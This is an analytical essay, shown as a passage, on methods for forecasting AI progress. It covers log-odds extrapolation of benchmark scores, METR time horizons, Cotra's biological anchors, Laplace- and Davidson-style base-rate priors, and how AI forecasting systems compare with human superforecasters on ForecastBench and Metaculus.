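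The usual remedy is to draw the line in log-odds, the scale in METR's formula. Equal steps on this scale multiply the odds by the same number. Doubling the odds, for example, takes a score from 2% to about 4%, from 50% to 67%, or from 94% to 97%. Because equal steps change the percentage least near 0% and 100% and most in the middle, a straight line in log-odds becomes an S-shaped curve in percentages. If AI's ability rises steadily in METR's formula, time horizons grow exponentially and the log-odds of solving any given task rise in a straight line, so extending the trend in time horizons and extending scores in log-odds rest on much the same assumption.

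A forecaster can use this scale to extrapolate scores on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems, but the result depends on the starting score they choose. The best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%. To predict the score nine months later by continuing 2025's rate of progress, the forecaster would need the best score from before 2025. That was either 2% or 24%, depending on whether they counted o3, a model OpenAI announced in late December 2024.

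| Score at the start of 2025 | Projection in percentage points | Projection in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (before o3) | 70% | 91% |
| 24% (after o3) | 53% | 55% |

Todd gives the score in September 2026 as 94%. Measured from 2%, the odds had doubled about five times in 2025, and continuing at that rate gives a forecast of 91%. Measured from 24%, they had doubled only about once, which gives 55%. Moving the start of the window by two weeks therefore changes the forecast by 36 percentage points. Even with the better starting point of 2%, using the wrong scale instead of odds lowers the forecast by 21 points. Averaging the two rates in log-odds gives 77%.

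There was a decent argument for starting at 2%, because AI often improves in jumps and a window that begins right after one makes the usual pace look slower than it is. The right baseline is easy to pick in hindsight, but a forecaster at the time could also have called o3 a one-off, since it brought OpenAI's new reasoning methods to a test on which almost nothing had worked.

The near match with 94% may also be partly luck, because the scores may not come from the same problems. The figures up to the end of 2025 predate the June 2026 version of FrontierMath, which corrected many faulty problems, and Todd doesn't say which version the September score comes from. Faulty problems matter a lot on this scale because they lower the highest achievable score. Suppose, hypothetically, that a fifth of the old problems were impossible to get right. Then 40.7% would be equivalent to 51% on a clean test,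 and the two log-odds projections for a clean test would be 94% and 67%.

A rate of improvement measured in log-odds also doesn't transfer from one test to another. On SWE-Bench Verified, the odds did not quite double between o3's score of 71.7% and the 80.9% reached at the end of 2025. Respondents in the AI Digest survey had expected more, because scores tend to rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the S-curve. Epoch AI agrees with their reasoning and is slightly puzzled that their forecast was too high. Faulty questions probably don't explain the shortfall, since separate analyses suggest that only 5% to 10% of them are flawed. The models Epoch AI had run had together solved 87% of the problems, though no single model had solved that many.

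### Many tests on one scale

Individual tests have quirks and soon become too easy, so forecasters would like a single measure that continues from one test to the next. Ho and colleagues built one in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), and it is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

One method of comparing AIs across different tests estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the AIs together. Suppose an old model scores 90% on an easy test and 10% on a hard one, while a new model has taken only the hard one and scored 50%. The old model's scores link the two tests, so the method can place the new model on the same scale even though it never took the easy test. With enough overlaps, the scale can stretch from models that could barely do arithmetic to models that prove theorems. Combining tests this way also makes any single saturated or badly made test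 matter less.

The index's drawback, as Nguyen and Fithian explain, is that it has no natural unit. A manager can understand a 27-hour task, but a gain of 10 index points has to be translated into something else first.

Lewis (2026) raises a more basic problem in *General capability*. He argues that saying AI is improving exponentially, or that progress has slowed, requires a scale on which every step represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree does on a thermometer. No such scale exists for AI capability. A higher score suggests a better model, but a small increase in score might reflect a large increase in ability, or the reverse. For some abilities, such as making scientific breakthroughs, any success at all would be transformative, and raising the success rate from zero to a few percent would matter more than the later rise from 10% to 90%.

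This is a serious problem for claims about how fast AI is improving. For instance, Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's estimate that Anthropic's AI is advancing at twice its former rate compares gains on the Epoch index. If the index's points became easier to gain over time, part of the doubling would be an artefact. The problem matters much less for a forecast that a score will pass 90% by June, because the series only has to keep behaving as it has, whatever each point represents. Lewis's objection applies in full when someone has to decide which index value counts as human-level AI.

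### When the tests run out

Extrapolation needs new data points, and they are getting harder to produce. In January METR increased its number of long tasks from 14 to 31, and the upper limit for Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. Within months, estimates for newer models were imprecise again. Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks in the set at least some of the time. Because the model had nearly saturated the set, METR's confidence interval for its time horizon extended to 66 hours.

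Longer tasks are expensive to calibrate because people have to be timed doing them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than $1 million. If time horizons grow tenfold a year, the cost of timing people on tasks that long will grow tenfold a year too, unless METR uses fewer tasks or relies more on guesswork. Sarma and colleagues add that test questions leak into training data, which can raise scores without any gain in ability.

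The measure may also lose its meaning for very long tasks. A one-hour task such as fixing one bug is hard to divide between people, because each step depends on the one before. A year-long project nearly always breaks down into smaller pieces, and Cotra suspects that many large software projects are really collections of tasks that each take a few weeks. If so, an AI that reliably handled 80-hour tasks could manage projects of any size by dividing them up, and its time horizon would increase without limit. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since splitting up a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need.

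### Test scores and useful work

The tasks in METR's main series have answers that a computer can check. The November update also included tasks that call for judgement, and models did worse on those. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

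Epoch AI had a similar experience when it gave six models some of its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's capabilities index, met the organisation's standard for an employee.

Data from inside AI companies allow a rough estimate of the gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how well the company's coding agents perform in actual research. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models. Given the 46% success rate, their 50% time horizon is probably under three hours, about a tenth of what METR measured on checkable tasks.

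Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a much larger gap by requiring 80% success. He converts index scores into METR-style horizons and estimates that the best models should have handled 26.7-hour tasks in September. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of 12 and 9 minutes. When he compares his estimates with the internal figures for the same models, the ratios fall to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

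The larger ratios are probably inflated. In November METR found horizons of at most 27 hours at 50% success. The 80% horizon is normally several times shorter, so 26.7 hours at 80% in September looks too high, at least by the standard of METR's new tasks. Naam's figure is itself extrapolated from a different measure.

Comparisons at high success rates are also sensitive to impossible tasks, which Naam lists among the objections to his argument. METR removes tasks that turn out to be broken, but an employer can't remove every request that nobody could meet because the data are missing or the idea is wrong. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an AI must complete 94% of the rest to succeed at 80% overall. For the invented AI with a two-hour horizon, that would cut the 80% horizon from 26 minutes to 5, while the 50% horizon would fall only from 128 minutes to 85.

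Even so, a tenfold gap at 50% success is large, and its effect on a forecast depends on whether it is constant. If it is, useful work lags the test results by about three and a third doublings, which is one year at METR's latest rate and about two at the rate it published in March 2025. If the gap is growing, useful work follows a slower trend than the test results, which are then a poor guide to it. Naam believes the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmarks would suggest. But four months is a short window, and researchers may hand over messier tasks as their agents improve, which would hold down the measured horizon.

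However, AI companies' revenue grew nearly fivefold in 2025, which Epoch AI says is faster than either optimists or sceptics about AI progress expected. Epoch AI contrasts this growth with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models become more impressive at the pace the optimists predict, but more useful at the pace the sceptics predict. Customers may still be paying for help with tasks far shorter than 27 hours.

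### Biological anchors

In 2020 AI could do too little for anyone to plot a series like METR's. Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, forecast the inputs to AI instead. Her model started with estimates of how much computation it would take to train transformative AI. Some were based on biology, such as the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood. The model then projected how fast computing would get cheaper, how much more developers would spend on it, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the amount needed. In the model, transformative AI becomes likely around the year when someone can afford enough computation. Her median was in the early 2050s.

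A later review on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, concluded that most of the model's inputs had held up, but its estimate of algorithmic progress had not. When Cotra built the model, the only attempt to measure algorithmic progress was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, who found that the computation needed to match a given score in image recognition halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress, with a halving every two to three years. Ho and colleagues have since estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, which means the computation needed halves every four to five months.

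A simplified calculation with invented round numbers shows how much the assumed rate of algorithmic progress matters. Suppose training transformative AI takes a trillion times more effective computation than a large model used in 2020, and cheaper chips and bigger budgets multiply the available computation by 1.8 each year. If better algorithms halve the requirement every two and a half years, there is enough computation in 2052. With Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months, there is enough in 2045, and with Ho and colleagues' sixfold yearly improvement, there is enough in about 2032. So even if Cotra had used Hernandez and Brown's figure unchanged, her date would have been much too late by Ho and colleagues' estimate. Nobody knows yet when transformative AI will arrive, so her median hasn't been proved wrong, but AI has advanced much further by 2026 than her model's pace implied.

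One commenter under the review offered the less charitable explanation that social pressure may have largely settled Cotra's answer in advance, so that a higher figure for algorithmic progress would have led her to adjust something else until the date looked respectable. The reply was that she had little freedom over that input, with only one study to draw on, and that the rest of the model was roughly right. The commenter answered that when Cotra shortened her timelines in 2022, she listed about five changes, none of which simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress. This suggests that a reasonable person could have reached an earlier date in 2020 in other ways.

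Either version is hard to prove, and a forecaster doesn't need to prove one. Anyone could see in 2020 that a crucial input rested on one study of image recognition, and that small changes to that input moved the answer by many years. This justified a very wide range of dates, whatever Cotra's best guess was.

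## Base rates for an event that has never happened

Researchers have been trying to build human-level AI since a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956 and have not yet succeeded, so the base rate is zero successes in 70 years. Every invention has a base rate of zero until someone makes it work, so forecasters can't use that rate directly as the probability that human-level AI will arrive. They need a way to estimate a probability above zero from a run of failures.

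### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that the chance of a sunrise is the same every day but unknown, and that before the first sunrise every value from 0 to 1 was equally likely. After N sunrises in N days, the chance of another is then (N + 1)/(N + 2), as if the observer had seen one extra day with a sunrise and one without. After about 5,000 years of sunrises, this rule puts the chance of no sunrise tomorrow at 1 in 1,826,215, a figure that *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls a "perhaps regretful example".

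Applied to AI, Laplace's rule of succession treats each year without human-level AI as a failed trial. After 70 such years, the rule gives human-level AI a 1 in 72 chance of arriving next year and a 12% chance of arriving within ten years.

Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), written for Open Philanthropy, includes the same calculation with data up to 2020, which gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He then explains why the 20% figure is too high. In 1956 the rule would have given a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% in the first ten, though ambitious research projects almost never succeed that fast. The answer also depends on how long a trial lasts, which is an arbitrary choice. The ten-year figure rises to 99% if a trial lasts a month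 instead of a year, and falls to 83% if it lasts two years.

Laplace's rule also assumes that success is possible. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane allowed for the possibility that it isn't, and *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) shows that the chance of success on the next try then falls with the square of the number of failures. Someone who began with even odds that human-level AI is impossible would now put the chance of it arriving next year at 1 in 5,184 (72 squared).

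### Choosing the chance of success in the first year

Davidson keeps Laplace's method but lets the forecaster choose when the effort began, what counts as one trial and how likely the first trial was to succeed. (Another setting controls how quickly failures lower the estimate, and he mostly leaves it at Laplace's value.) If the first trial had a 1 in N chance, then after n failures the chance for the next trial is:

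1 / (N + n)

If each year since 1956 counts as one trial, and the first trial had a 1 in 300 chance of success, then after 70 failures the chance of success in the next year is 1/370, or 0.27%. The chance of ten more failures is 369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379, which simplifies to 369/379, so the chance of success within ten years is 10/379, or about 2.6%. If the first trial had a 1 in 50 chance instead, the ten-year chance is about 7.8%.

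The 70 failures hardly matter in the first case. With a first-trial chance of 1 in 300, the chance of success within ten years was 3.2% before anyone had started, and seven decades of failure have lowered it only to 2.6%. Davidson concludes that people who give AGI a very low chance can't justify it by the failures alone. They must also think that when research began, AGI already looked likely to take centuries or millennia.

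He based his 1 in 300 on four reference classes.

| Reference class | Chance of success in the first year | Davidson's view of the class |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; cautiously 1/300, optimistically 1/50 | Most informative |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| High-impact technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Weakly informative |
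| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

Davidson lists 11 successful efforts to develop ambitious technologies, which took a median of 75 years. The list leaves out failed efforts, so his cautious estimate is much lower than those cases alone suggest.

We can check the method by applying it to other technologies that were under development in 2020. A commenter on *Report on Semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a forum post that introduced Davidson's work, said the same prior should apply to mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and the defeat of ageing. If scientists are pursuing ten such technologies, giving each a high probability of success on the first trial would imply a stream of world-changing inventions that nobody expects.

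Davidson calls all four arguments "fairly weak" and thinks any first-trial chance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 is reasonable. A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, an explainer of the method, called the prior useless because AI research had no clear-cut "first trial". That objection is partly about wording. A first-trial chance of 1 in 300 is equivalent to a 50% chance that the work takes more than 299 years, which can be stated without identifying a first trial, although nobody knows how to check that claim either.

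### Counting effort instead of years

A year of AI research in 1960 involved far fewer people than a year does now, so Davidson also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI. He assumed that this total grows by 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for US research in general, which gives a year of AI research about two and a half times as many trials as a year in a typical field. If each year of AI research counts as two and a half years, the 1 in 300 prior gives about 5% for the next ten years instead of 2.6%. The extra past failures lower the estimate, but because the first-trial chance is so low, they matter less than the extra future trials.

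Defining trials by computing power raises the estimate further. Each trial is a 1% increase in the most computation anyone has used to develop an AI system, and falling prices and growing budgets allow many such increases within a few years. A forecaster can also argue that the effort only really began once computers were powerful enough, in which case the earlier failures barely count.

Davidson's central estimates of the probability of AGI by 2036 were 4% based on calendar years, 8% based on research effort and 15% based on computing power. He combined them, allowed for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and arrived at 8%. Plausible inputs gave anything from 1% to 18%. He also calculated that the 8% would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025.

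Some of his inputs now look too low. In his conservative scenario, the computation used in the largest training run grows about 2,200-fold between 2020 and 2036. The largest run in 2020, GPT-3's, used about 3 × 10²³ operations. Kokotajlo forecast about 170 times that for 2024, in one of the technical forecasts that Nardo found had held up. On a logarithmic scale, this is two-thirds of the scenario's growth in a quarter of the time.

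### How evidence changes the prior

Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and received only annual updates on the number of AI researchers, the computing power they used and whether they had built AGI. Forecasters who also know about language models can take this person's estimate as a prior and update it with Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior odds by how many times more likely the evidence is if human-level AI is near than if it isn't.

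A 2.6% chance is the same as odds of 10 to 369. If what AI can do today is 20 times more likely in a world where human-level AI arrives within ten years than in one where it doesn't, the odds become 200 to 369, or a probability of about 35%. The table shows the ten-year probability for three priors and evidence of different strengths.

| First-trial chance | No other evidence | Evidence 5 times likelier | 20 times likelier | 400 times likelier |
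|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 4% | 16% | 79% |
| 1 in 300 | 2.6% | 12% | 35% | 92% |
| 1 in 50 | 7.8% | 30% | 63% | 97% |

With no other evidence, the highest of the three forecasters' figures is about eight times the lowest. Given evidence that is 400 times more likely if human-level AI is near than if it is not, all three think it will probably arrive within ten years, and their choice of prior no longer matters much.

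But nobody can measure the factor of 20, because that would take a collection of worlds with AI like today's, some of which reached human-level AI within a decade. A forecaster can still work out what the factor implies about their other beliefs. A factor of 20 means that if human-level AI were more than ten years away, the chance of seeing AI as capable as today's would be at most 5%. A forecaster might instead think there was a 30% chance that AI could prove theorems and write software while still being decades from running a company. In that case, they can't consistently use a factor above 3.3.

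The same arithmetic also describes the disagreement between LEAP and the AI Futures Project. With the 1 in 300 prior, the LEAP experts' roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039 implies a factor of about 7, while the AI Futures Project's 35% to 65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 implies a factor of roughly 200 to 700. The factors are not strictly comparable because the deadlines and definitions differ, but the gap is far too large for a different prior to explain.

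Scored forecasts can provide part of the factor, since a result is evidence for whichever group gave it the higher probability. But in the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI early and those who expected it late forecast benchmarks about equally well, so the 2025 scores probably gave a factor close to 1.

Expert surveys offer little help in setting the factor. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while their median date for full automation of labour was 2116. Businesses would need time to adopt the machines, but 69 years seems a long time for that. Rewording the same question also moved the answers by 10 to 15 years.

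Forecasters can also easily count the same evidence twice. Longer time horizons and higher benchmark scores largely reflect the same advances, so if each finding alone would multiply the odds by 20, the two together don't multiply them by 400. And if a forecaster's prior already includes growth in computing power, the forecaster can't count that growth again as new evidence that human-level AI is near.

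### Which past cases are similar?

The choice of prior still matters unless the evidence is very strong, and people disagree about which past cases to take it from. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, discuss a philosophers' example about a rodeo. Of 1,000 people who attended, 10 paid. Nine of the 10 Boy Scouts there paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is a Canadian former Boy Scout, and nobody else there was both. The chance that he didn't pay is 99%, 10% or 33%, depending on whether he counts as an attendee, a Scout or a Canadian, and nobody can tell from the data which is right. The philosopher Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that treating probabilities as personal degrees of belief doesn't avoid the problem.

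A base rate drawn from past transformative technologies favours a late date for AGI. Davidson assumes that history contains two developments comparable to AGI, and he gives more weight to years with more technological progress, since ancient years had so little. The result quantifies superforecasters' tendency to expect little change. But two cases are a very small sample, and Davidson allows that the true number could be zero.

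The record of failed AI predictions also favours a late date. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within 20 years. But this reference class can't contain a success until human-level AI arrives, because until then every prediction of it has either failed or not yet come due. The class also overlaps with the 70 years of failure that the prior already includes. And recent forecasts that were wrong have often put AI advances too late. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario had AI beating people at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025; it happened in 2022.

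Economic history can support a forecast of either steady or explosive growth, depending on the period. US output per person has grown at a steady rate for 150 years, even as electricity and computers spread, which suggests that growth won't explode soon. But over thousands of years, world economic growth has sped up, and Davidson cites several models that extrapolate this trend to much faster growth this century. Human-level AI is one of the few things that might cause such an acceleration.

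The reference class that most favours an early date is the time AI has taken to go from first success on a task to expert level. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) and its companion pages cover the games and image recognition in this table. The figure for science questions comes from the International AI Safety Report, as cited in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026).

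| Task | Progress | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | About 49 years |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | About 20 years |
| Image recognition (ImageNet) | Untrained to trained human | 3 years |
| PhD-level science questions | Near-random to expert | 15 months |

AI can already do some of the work in most desk jobs, so if the time it has recently taken to reach expert performance is typical, it should be only a few years from expert performance in those jobs. That estimate depends on the skill level from which the time is measured. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) points out that Go programs took 20 years to get from very weak play to beating a world champion, but only six months to get there from their first win against a professional.

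The table also includes only tasks on which AI reached a high level, which makes progress look faster than it is across all tasks. And most of the fast cases are tests. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (2026) found that initially hard tests of robots handling objects saturated within 7 to 21 months. But it counts a test as saturated once the best system succeeds at least half the time on 90% of the tasks, and a robot that failed half the time would be too unreliable for warehouse work.

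One way to judge these classes is to ask whether human-level AI differs from the members of a class more than they differ from one another. If it does, the class is an analogy and deserves less weight. By this test, all four are analogies, though the times to expert level are at least drawn from AI.

A forecaster can average several reference classes, but should first give less weight to any that fit the record poorly. Davidson gives an example with equal initial weights on first-trial chances of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. A plain average gives a 9.5% chance of AGI by 2036. But the 1 in 10 figure implied an 88% chance of AGI by 2020. Because AGI had not arrived by then, that figure's weight falls from 33% to 7%, and the average falls to 5.4%.

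Some forecasters use base rates more loosely, as a hedge in case their other reasoning is wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* keeps some probability on dates after 2045 partly for this reason. This seems sensible, and it doesn't require choosing a reference class.

### Events with many past cases

Roth and Tolbert argue that the reference class problem shrinks when people make many predictions of the same kind. If two models fit the past equally well but often give different predictions, forecasters can use the outcomes in those cases to show that at least one model is wrong and to help correct it. They can do this for many events that matter to AI, such as product launches and new laws, but not for the arrival of human-level AI.

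Suppose a chipmaker has announced ten release dates and missed seven of them. Laplace's rule gives an 8/12, or 67%, chance that it will miss the next one. The rule's assumptions move the estimate only slightly from the observed 70%. If the whole industry misses only 40% of its dates, the forecaster can use past launches to check whether a company's own record or the industry's predicts better. The same approach works for adoption, since the forecaster can look up how long earlier office software took to spread from a tenth of firms to half.

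The right reference class for a law is often easy to find. Only a few percent of the bills introduced in the US Congress become law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than six decades. An AI measure attached to the defence bill is therefore much more likely to become law than the same measure on its own.

Even a well-measured base rate can become unreliable if AI changes the process behind it. Of Davidson's four classes, mathematical conjectures had the best data, with about one in 170 open ones solved each year. AI now solves open problems too, so that rate is no longer a good guide to how long a conjecture will stay open. People still mostly set the pace of legislatures and corporate purchasing departments, so the past records of these institutions should remain useful for longer.

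## Whether AI forecasters can forecast AI

AI forecasters are quick and good at tedious research, such as looking up how often a legislature passes a certain kind of bill. They are now roughly as accurate as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions about politics, economics and business. Their accuracy on questions about AI is harder to judge because the main tournaments mix those questions in with everything else, but AI forecasters were badly wrong on the best-known question of this kind.

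### How an AI forecaster works

An AI forecaster is built on a general-purpose language model, which can produce a probability by itself but has no information about events after its training data ends. Developers therefore let it search the web, read what it finds and search again. Two minutes into the question about colds, FutureSearch's system had started three sub-agents and read 16 websites, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

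Most builders run the process several times and pool the answers. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds describe two systems in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that shared second place on ForecastBench in January 2026, behind the superforecasters. xAI gave an early version of its Grok 4.20 model the question, web search and a tool for running code, then averaged eight forecasts. A more elaborate system from Cassi AI, a forecasting company, splits the question into sub-questions, writes search queries and discards irrelevant or outdated results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model uses their reasoning to produce a final probability. If that probability differs a lot from the price on a prediction market, a model reviews it again.

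Some builders add a last step, recalibration, which corrects for habitual over- or underconfidence. They fit a formula to the system's past forecasts:

corrected log-odds = a + b × original log-odds

If a is 0 and b is 1.5, a 70% forecast becomes 78%, and a 5% forecast becomes about 1%. Cassi skips this step because it finds current models are already fairly well calibrated.

The forecaster Robert de Neufville works with Preseen, another AI forecasting company. In August 2025 he wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. A year later, *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) explained why he had changed his mind. He now thinks judgement matters less than he used to believe, because people often use it in place of analysis they don't have time to do. Preseen's system has read Ethiopian election results in Amharic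 and checked Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. He estimates that an AI can do in half an hour what would take him a week.

### ForecastBench

On ForecastBench, forecasters answer a new round of 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Software uses data series to generate half of the questions, such as whether a measure of expected inflation will be higher in a year. Prediction platforms supply the other half, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The questions differ from round to round, so the Forecasting Research Institute adjusts each Brier score for their difficulty.

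*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) gave superforecasters a score of 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, a score of 0.101. The best models were improving by about 0.016 a year. A linear extrapolation put parity in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. In July 2026, the institute announced that AI had probably reached parity.

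| Questions | Parity projected in October 2025 | Parity projected in January 2026 | Parity reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| From data series | June 2026 | June 2026 | May 2026 |
| From prediction platforms | March 2026 | August 2026 | July 2026 |
| Overall | November 2026 | November 2026 | July 2026 |

(The overall date could be later than both of the others because different models led on the two kinds of question.)

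The evidence for parity is that statistical tests found no clear difference in accuracy. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, a test of whether Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave a p-value of 0.41. The p-values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were around 0.15. The institute considers the results more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

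The projection was very good for a forecast of an AI milestone. In a 2025 podcast, Nate Silver guessed that AI would take 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, and the economist Tyler Cowen guessed one or two. LEAP asked its panel when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. The medians, published in February 2026, were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Those medians may yet prove right, because beating a score is harder than matching it, but the straight-line projection currently looks better than any of them.

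This was a fairly easy trend to extrapolate, though. AI was only about a year's progress away from superforecaster level, and superforecasters had taken the same test, so their score gave a clear target on the same scale as the trend. For human-level AI, forecasters have to extrapolate much further, towards a threshold they can't agree on.

The match is also less exact than it looks in the table. The October projection came from models with basic prompts and no access to news, while the systems that reached parity in July could search and pool forecasts. Alexander estimates that ordinary models are about six months behind specialised forecasters. If so, ordinary models would catch up with the superforecasters around the turn of the year, close to the original date.

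### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, disputed the July result within days in *Not So Fast*. Its first objection is that the superforecasters' score comes from a single round in July 2024, in which they worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts as news arrives, and teams beat individuals in the Good Judgment Project's experiments.

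The Forecasting Research Institute had already conceded in its announcement that it last collected superforecasts in 2024 and that its statistical comparison becomes less reliable with time. It promised a new round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment replied that the results of another round of the same kind would also become outdated. It wants a live contest in which forecasters work in teams, update their forecasts and answer questions that decision-makers have asked for.

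The human score dates from 2024, which could favour either humans or AI in the comparison. Superforecasters would probably do better today with AI tools. But their score on platform questions depends on how much they beat the market price, and that may have become harder since 2024 as AI forecasters started trading.

Good Judgment also doubts that the platform questions test judgement about new situations, which is the institute's reason for valuing them. A forecaster with a good database has an advantage on some of them, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

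The AI systems may also be copying market prices. Entrants can see a recent market price for each platform question, and GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 423,396 resolved forecasts, found that submitting the displayed price unchanged scores 70.9 on the benchmark's index, where higher is better. Superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6. The institute's own basic runs scored about 68 when the model saw the price and about 52 when it didn't, barely above the 50 for answering 50% every time.

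So most AI entrants would have done better to copy the market price exactly. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to doing significantly better. Both seem to add information beyond the price, and the superforecasters also saw the price, so copying doesn't explain why the two score about the same. But the evidence that the superforecasters beat the market comes from only 57 questions.

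Good Judgment also cites a test by the *Financial Times* on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. An AI system did about as well as the market, partly because it relied on market prices, while superforecasters did better. Before the September 2025 meeting, for example, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100% and the market put it in the low 90s. The Fed cut rates, but going from 92% to 100% improves a Brier score by only 0.0064, so it would take many such meetings to show that the extra confidence was skill.

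### Ten professionals and ten bots

Metaculus uses fresh human forecasts, which deals with Good Judgment's main complaint. In its spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots answered 297 questions, and ten professionals with excellent records on the site answered 99 of them. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it, while the bots had an hour and a half and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus chose a team of the ten best bots by ranking them on the questions the professionals had not answered, so luck on the shared questions couldn't put a bot on the team.

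On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is 100 times the natural logarithm of a ratio, the probability it gave to the actual outcome divided by the probability the professionals gave. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. If the professionals said 70%, the bots said 57%, and the event happens, the bots score about −20.

| Season | Bot team's average score per question |
|---|---|
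| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The bots made no visible progress against the professionals for the first year, then closed nearly the whole gap within about nine months. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer difference, meaning that two equally good teams would usually end up at least that far apart by chance. This doesn't prove the teams are equal. The 95% interval for the spring result ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so either team could have been slightly better. Individual professionals also still do well, with nine of the ten beating every bot in spring and four doing so in summer.

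Both ForecastBench and Metaculus use questions whose answers aren't known yet. Epoch AI points out that this removes the risk of models having seen the answers in training. Testing on old questions, called backtesting, appeals to builders because it gives immediate results. But the outcomes may be in the model's training data, and an instruction to ignore them doesn't remove them from the model. Search can also reveal answers if an article is misdated or was updated after publication.

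Even rare leaks matter when scores are this close. *AIA Forecaster* reported a Brier score of 0.108 on old ForecastBench questions, compared with 0.111 for superforecasters, and found leaks in 1.65% of its search results. A system that would score 0.111 without leaks could reach 0.108 if leaks revealed the answers to fewer than 3% of the questions.

People and AI may also tie on ordinary questions even if one understands much more than the other. In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, Reeves attributes most forecasting error to chance and expects AI to end up only slightly better than the best people. If he is right, people and AI are tied because both are close to the limit of what can be predicted, and one could still be far ahead on questions where knowledge matters more than chance.

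### Their record on AI

AI capability may be one of those subjects. In November 2026, Alexander wrote that top human and AI superforecasters had both underestimated AI progress every year. As an example, he said that in the summer they had put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem in 2026 at 5%. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September.

One miss can't establish a bias, since events with a true chance of 5% happen one time in 20. AI forecasters have been competitive with the best human forecasters for only about a year, so most of the record behind "every year" comes from humans. The scores Todd compiled in October, in which superforecasters were furthest off, are also for human forecasters.

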